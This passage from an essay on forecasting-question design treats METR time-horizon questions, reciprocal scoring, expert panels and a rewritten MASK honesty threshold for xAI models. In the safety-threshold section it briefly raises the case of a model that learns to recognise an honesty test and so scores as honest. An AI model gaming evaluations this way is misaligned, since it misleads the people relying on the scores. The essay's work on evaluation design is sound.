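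Finally, the criteria should name who decides when the other rules don't settle the question. A named decider, such as one of Metaculus's Resolution Councils, can deal with a failure nobody foresaw, but forecasters must then predict the decision as well. A platform can reduce such cases by inviting forecasters to look for gaps in the first few days after a question opens. Metaculus is most willing to clarify a question then, because people can update their forecasts with little effect on their scores. After a question closes, Metaculus demands stronger evidence from anyone who says the criteria were unclear.

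### Rewriting a question about METR's chart

Take the question "Will a model reach a 48-hour time horizon on METR's chart by the end of 2027?" It looks clear, but almost every phrase leaves something open:

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "a model" | Whether an unreleased model counts |
| "reach" | Whether METR's central estimate is enough, or the whole confidence interval must be above 48 hours |
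| "48-hour time horizon" | Whether the success rate is 50% or 80% |
| "METR's chart" | Which set of tasks counts, and whether a figure counts if METR calls it unreliable |
| "by the end of 2027" | Whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to METR's publication |

The choice of success rate alone can change the answer by years. If the curve has a slope of 0.6, a model with an 80% horizon of 48 hours has a 50% horizon of about 480 hours. The interval matters too. The interval Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, so a reader who looked only at the upper end could have said that a 48-hour horizon was already possible.

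The type of task matters even more. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. If METR ever puts horizons for several kinds of task on one page, a forecast question that cites only "METR's chart" will not identify a single number.

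The 48-hour threshold is also too low for a question that opens now. Faisal reports that the best models on METR's updated chart can finish tasks of about a work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon would pass 48 hours in about a month. Even with the long-run doubling time of 196 days, it would reach about 168 hours by the end of 2027. Raising the threshold to 167 hours, about a month of work, would make the question more informative without changing the rest of it. With either threshold, the writer should first check the latest table to make sure the horizon hasn't already passed it. Metaculus once had to resolve a question about whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature as Ambiguous because Facebook had already introduced it.

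With the original threshold, a finished version could read:

> *Will a public AI model have a 50% time horizon of at least 48 hours on METR's software tasks by 31 December 2027?*
>
> This question is about how well AI performs METR's tasks. The answer comes from METR's figures unless clause 5 applies.
>
> 1. The resolver reads METR's time-horizon page and data file at 12:00 UTC on 31 January 2028. The answer is "Yes" if METR gives a central estimate of at least 48 hours of human working time, at 50% success, for a model that the public could use by 31 December 2027. The estimate must use the tasks METR introduced on 20 November 2026. It counts even if METR calls it unreliable. Later corrections do not count.
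> 2. The answer is "No" if no estimate qualifies, METR has measured models released after 30 June 2027 from at least two developers, and METR has not described any model as too capable to measure.
> 3. If the page or file is unavailable, the resolver uses the latest copy saved in January 2028, then METR's public data repository.
> 4. If METR has stopped using the November 2026 tasks, its new figures count only if the estimate for each of the three highest-scoring models measured on both sets of tasks changed by less than 25%.
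> 5. In every other case, three people whom the platform names when the question opens decide by majority, by 31 March 2028, whether METR's method and the November 2026 tasks would more likely than not have given at least 48 hours. They may use evidence published by 31 January 2028. They may not bet on the question or work for METR or an AI developer. If one cannot serve, a reserve named in advance takes over. If fewer than three can serve, the platform annuls the question.

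The easiest way to test such a text is to try it on things that could plausibly happen:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's highest estimate is 55 hours in October 2027, and METR corrects it to 44 in January, having measured recent models from two developers | "No" |
| METR gives a model 60 hours but calls the figure unreliable | "Yes" |
| A model comes out on 20 December, and METR gives it 70 hours on 20 January | "Yes" |
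| METR says only that the best model is above 40 hours and too capable to measure | The panel decides |
| METR publishes nothing after April 2027, when its highest estimate is 45 hours | The panel decides |
| METR changes its tasks, and the top three models move by 11%, 55% and 29% | The panel decides |

The correction in the first row is 20%, as large as the biggest one in March 2026. The last row uses the January 2026 changes for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3. The 25% limit is arbitrary, but it corresponds to about six weeks of progress at the post-2023 pace, and forecasters would know the limit from the start.

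The late-January reading date is a compromise. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks and that it may skip a release entirely. Waiting a month gives METR a chance to measure models from December, but a model it measures in February can't produce a "Yes" under the first clause. Waiting until the summer would catch more late measurements but delay forecasters' scores.

Clause 2 also requires recent measurements, so that nobody reads a confident "No" from a page that METR has not updated for eight months. METR tells readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models.

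No wording can remove the noise around the threshold. METR argued in its January post that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, yet this question resolves in opposite ways at 47 and 49 hours. Metaculus also allows numerical questions, which avoid a sharp cut-off. If forecasters give a distribution over the highest horizon, an estimate of 47 instead of 49 barely changes their scores. The writer can also leave the top of the range open. Metaculus resolved a question about US inflation in 2021 as "above 6.5" because the source's figure was higher than the range allowed. If METR can measure only up to 100 hours, a question with an open-ended range above 100 can still be resolved for a model that is too capable to measure, though forecasters can't earn credit for distinguishing between 150 hours and 500.

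Another design separates the survival of the source from the progress of AI. Metaculus has "conditional pairs", in which people forecast one question on the assumption that another resolves "Yes", and again on the assumption that it resolves "No". The condition could be whether METR will still publish comparable figures in January 2028, and the question to forecast could be whether the highest figure will be at least 48 hours. If METR stops, Metaculus annuls the forecast that assumed it would continue. Forecasts on the condition itself would give readers an explicit estimate of the risk that METR stops, which they otherwise have to guess. This design takes more work from forecasters, and it doesn't correct the bias that arises when METR is more likely to stop because models have become too capable.

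### Stored evidence and expert panels

A test of forecasters can use stored web pages instead of live ones. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman et al., 2025) tests AI forecasters this way on past events. The answers are already known, so a source that closes later can't affect them. Every forecaster also works from the same evidence, so a new model can take the test that an older one took a year before.

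Bosse and colleagues used a related design for their 1,499 questions. An AI agent researched each question on the live web between 21 and 27 October 2025 and saved what it found. Other models then gave probabilities based on the saved research, with instructions to treat the research date as the current date. Gemini 3 Pro came out too late to do its own research, so it used GPT-5's. Without the saved research, they would have had to drop the questions that had already resolved or let Gemini 3 Pro see later news.

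This arrangement measures judgment rather than research, since the model can't search for better information. A more serious problem is that a newer model may have learned the outcome in training, even if the instructions tell it to forecast from an earlier date. If a model as good as GPT-5 perfectly remembered the outcomes of one question in ten, its Brier score would improve from 0.149 to about 0.134, which is Gemini 3 Pro's score. Gemini came out before many of the questions had resolved, so memory can't explain much of its lead, but the same comparison would be far less convincing for a model released a year later. Stored tests therefore need a regular supply of events more recent than the newest model's training data.

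They also can't answer a question about the future. They can show which forecasters to trust, but someone who wants to know whether AI will automate a certain job by 2030 still needs a way to establish what happened.

An expert panel can resolve a question when no single source measures the outcome. The researchers who compiled the 2023 list of AI questions wanted a panel's best estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run and of the share of work time that people spend overseeing AI. Developers may not publish the first number, and no official statistic covers the second, but a panel can combine partial evidence.

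Panel members should write down their answers before discussing them, so that one confident person doesn't determine the result. If each member is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If all of them rely on the same mistaken report, adding members makes no difference. For a numerical answer, taking the median limits the influence of a single extreme estimate.

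Resolving a question this way can take a lot of effort. The 2023 list defines the automation of work as the fall in the human hours needed to produce the same output as in 2023, and its compilers expected that resolving such a question might take a small research project. For other questions, a panel adds little. The compilers doubted, for example, that a panel would know more than the forecasters it was judging about how much risk of human extinction comes from training a much larger model.

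### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Some platforms and researchers still want to reward careful thought about questions like that one. A method called reciprocal scoring divides forecasters into two groups and scores each person on how well they predict the other group's median. With a squared penalty, the score is:

penalty = (f − m)²

Here f is the person's forecast and m is the other group's median. Her expected penalty is lowest when f equals her expected value of m. If she believes the other group is careful and honest, she has no better guide to its median than her own careful estimate, so she has a reason to make one.

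The method fails when she knows something that the others don't. Suppose the available evidence suggests a 10% risk, but she has found more evidence that raises her estimate to 30%. If there is a 20% chance that the other group has found it too, she expects its median to be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. Her best forecast is then 14%, so the published result leaves out most of the effect of her evidence.

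The scores also don't reveal mistakes that both groups share. If both overestimate a risk for the same reason, they predict each other well and get excellent scores. They could even agree that everyone will answer 50%, which would give them all a penalty of zero without any research. Keeping the groups apart makes such an agreement harder, but they could still settle on an obvious round number without discussing it.

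A platform can weaken these incentives if it may eventually be able to score forecasts against the real outcome. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that it will do so instead of using the other group's median. The forecaster with extra evidence, who believes 30% but expects a median of 14%, should then answer 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 14% = 15.6%, which is still much closer to the expected median than to her own belief. Even if the two kinds of scoring are equally likely, she should answer 22%.

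Reciprocal scores are reasonable evidence of what careful people expect other careful people to think, but poor evidence that a risk is 10%. A company should not treat agreement between the two groups as a passed safety test. It may be more useful to also ask the same people questions that resolve within a year and give more weight to the forecasts of those who do well, although skill over one year may not carry over to events decades away.

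### What maintainers owe their users

Question writers can only partly protect their questions if a maintainer changes a measure without leaving a record. Maintainers can help most by announcing changes, keeping the old version available for a time, rerunning some old models on the new version, and publishing the raw results.

METR does much of this. Its time-horizon page has a dated list of updates, lets readers switch between versions, and links to the analysis code and raw data. In January 2026, METR published the data for both versions of its measure. It had also tested one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI retired those models. Nobody could have produced those two results later, so maintainers have good reason to follow developers' retirement dates and test models beforehand.

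The published data let outsiders check METR's work, as ErnestScribbler did, but they don't show whether the stronger professionals got the harder tasks, so ErnestScribbler had to ask METR. Even when raw data are public, they may not include the information needed to address a particular doubt.

How many old models a maintainer should rerun depends on what users need. In METR's January comparison, the scores of five newer models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, rose by a geometric mean of 23%. If these were a random sample of similar models, the 95% interval for the average change would run from about 2% to 48%. The interval for one further model would be much wider, from a fall of about 22% to a rise of 92%. Five reruns are therefore enough to tell whether a series has shifted, but not to convert the score of a model that nobody reran, so the maintainer has to rerun any model that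 a question names.

Reruns take a lot of computing and staff time. METR makes six attempts at each task, or around 1,000 runs per model, and people then review suspicious results. A small maintainer could limit reruns to the current leader, a model near the middle of the range, and a model named in many open questions. It could also announce a change a month ahead, so that platforms have time to save the old figures and clarify their questions.

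Publishing all of a test's tasks can damage it, because developers may train on them. METR avoids this by publishing scores for all its tasks but keeping most of the tasks private. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues makes documentation especially important because, according to Faisal, human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. If METR later replaces an estimate with a measured time, users will need the old value to see how much of a change in a model's horizon came from the model.

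### Rewriting a safety threshold

xAI's old 50% limit on MASK, the test of lying under pressure, came with no instructions for a missing score, a changed test or a result near zero. A company could keep the number and write the rest like this:

> Before release, the company runs MASK on every mode that customers will be able to use. It publishes the test version, grader and settings in advance, and reports every run. A mode passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its dishonesty rate is below 50%. A mode without a valid score does not pass, whatever the reason, and the company holds it back until it passes the backup test named in this policy. If the test or grader changes, the company runs its previous model on both versions and publishes the results. Until then, the company uses the old version to decide whether a mode passes. If the old version no longer works, the mode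 must pass the backup test. If two successive models score below 5%, passing MASK is no longer enough for release, and the company adopts a harder test within 90 days. Until it does, outside testers must look for deception in each new model and publish their findings before release. If a later valid result shows that a released mode is over the limit, the company withdraws that mode until it passes. A change to this policy applies only to models that the company has not yet begun to test.

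These rules would have changed several of xAI's decisions. With 1,000 questions, a model's measured rate must be below about 47% to keep the upper end of its confidence interval under 50%, so Grok 4.1 would have failed at 49%. The multi-agent mode of Grok 4.20 had no score, so xAI would have had to hold it back or use the backup test. Grok 4.5 would have passed at 0.67%, but a second result that low would have required a harder test.

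A model that almost never lies on MASK may be honest, or it may have learned to recognise this kind of test, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The fifth clause therefore calls for different evidence instead of banning the model. On a test of dangerous abilities, by contrast, if a model passes nearly every task, the company should treat the threshold as met until other evidence shows that it isn't.

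The third clause has the greatest drawbacks. A technical fault could delay a harmless product for weeks while competitors release theirs, and staff would feel pressure to accept an easy substitute. Naming the backup in advance reduces that pressure, since the company chooses it before knowing which model will need it. The backup should come from a different maintainer and use a different grader, or one closure could remove both.

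The company still runs the test and can rewrite the policy for its next model. A delay before amendments take effect only stops it from changing the limit after seeing a bad result. Outside testers make it harder for the company to satisfy the fifth clause with a favourable internal judgment, but only if they have enough access to find problems.

### The case against long criteria

The rewritten METR question is more than fifteen times as long as the original. Many people who forecast for fun will not read five clauses about a missing data file, so they may forecast a different question from people who do. Each clause also adds terms that somebody can dispute. For example, "models that the public could use" might or might not include one that a company offers only to selected customers.

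Evidence also suggests that careful drafting doesn't catch every flaw. Bosse and colleagues kept a question only if one AI checker rated its clarity "great" and another rated it very certain that an agent could resolve the question. Outside forecasters then judged 12 of 149 such questions (8.1%) to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Metaculus concedes that even very well-crafted questions can't cover every possible outcome.

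This is a good argument against trying to list every failure, but a weaker one against having any rule for them. A short clause naming a decider covers the cases the writer missed. Specific clauses are worth adding only for failures that are fairly likely, such as a new task set at METR, or that two reasonable deciders would disagree about. A writer with room for only two additions should specify when the source will be read and who decides.

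Layout can make the longer text easier to read. Most forecasters need only the question and the main rule, so the clauses for unusual cases can come after those. A platform could also use one standard text for all its Arena questions, so that regular forecasters learn it once. Losing some forecasters to the longer text would still do less harm than annulling the question, which would waste every forecaster's work. If the number of forecasters fell from 40 to 30, the random part of the crowd's error would rise by only about 15%, assuming that individual errors are independent.

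The right length for the rules also depends on the stakes and on how long the question will stay open. A play-money question that closes next week doesn't need a panel. A contract with millions of dollars at stake, or a question that will stay open for five years, justifies a page of rules. Long rules for a safety threshold are unlikely to discourage readers, because the people who must follow them read them as part of their job.
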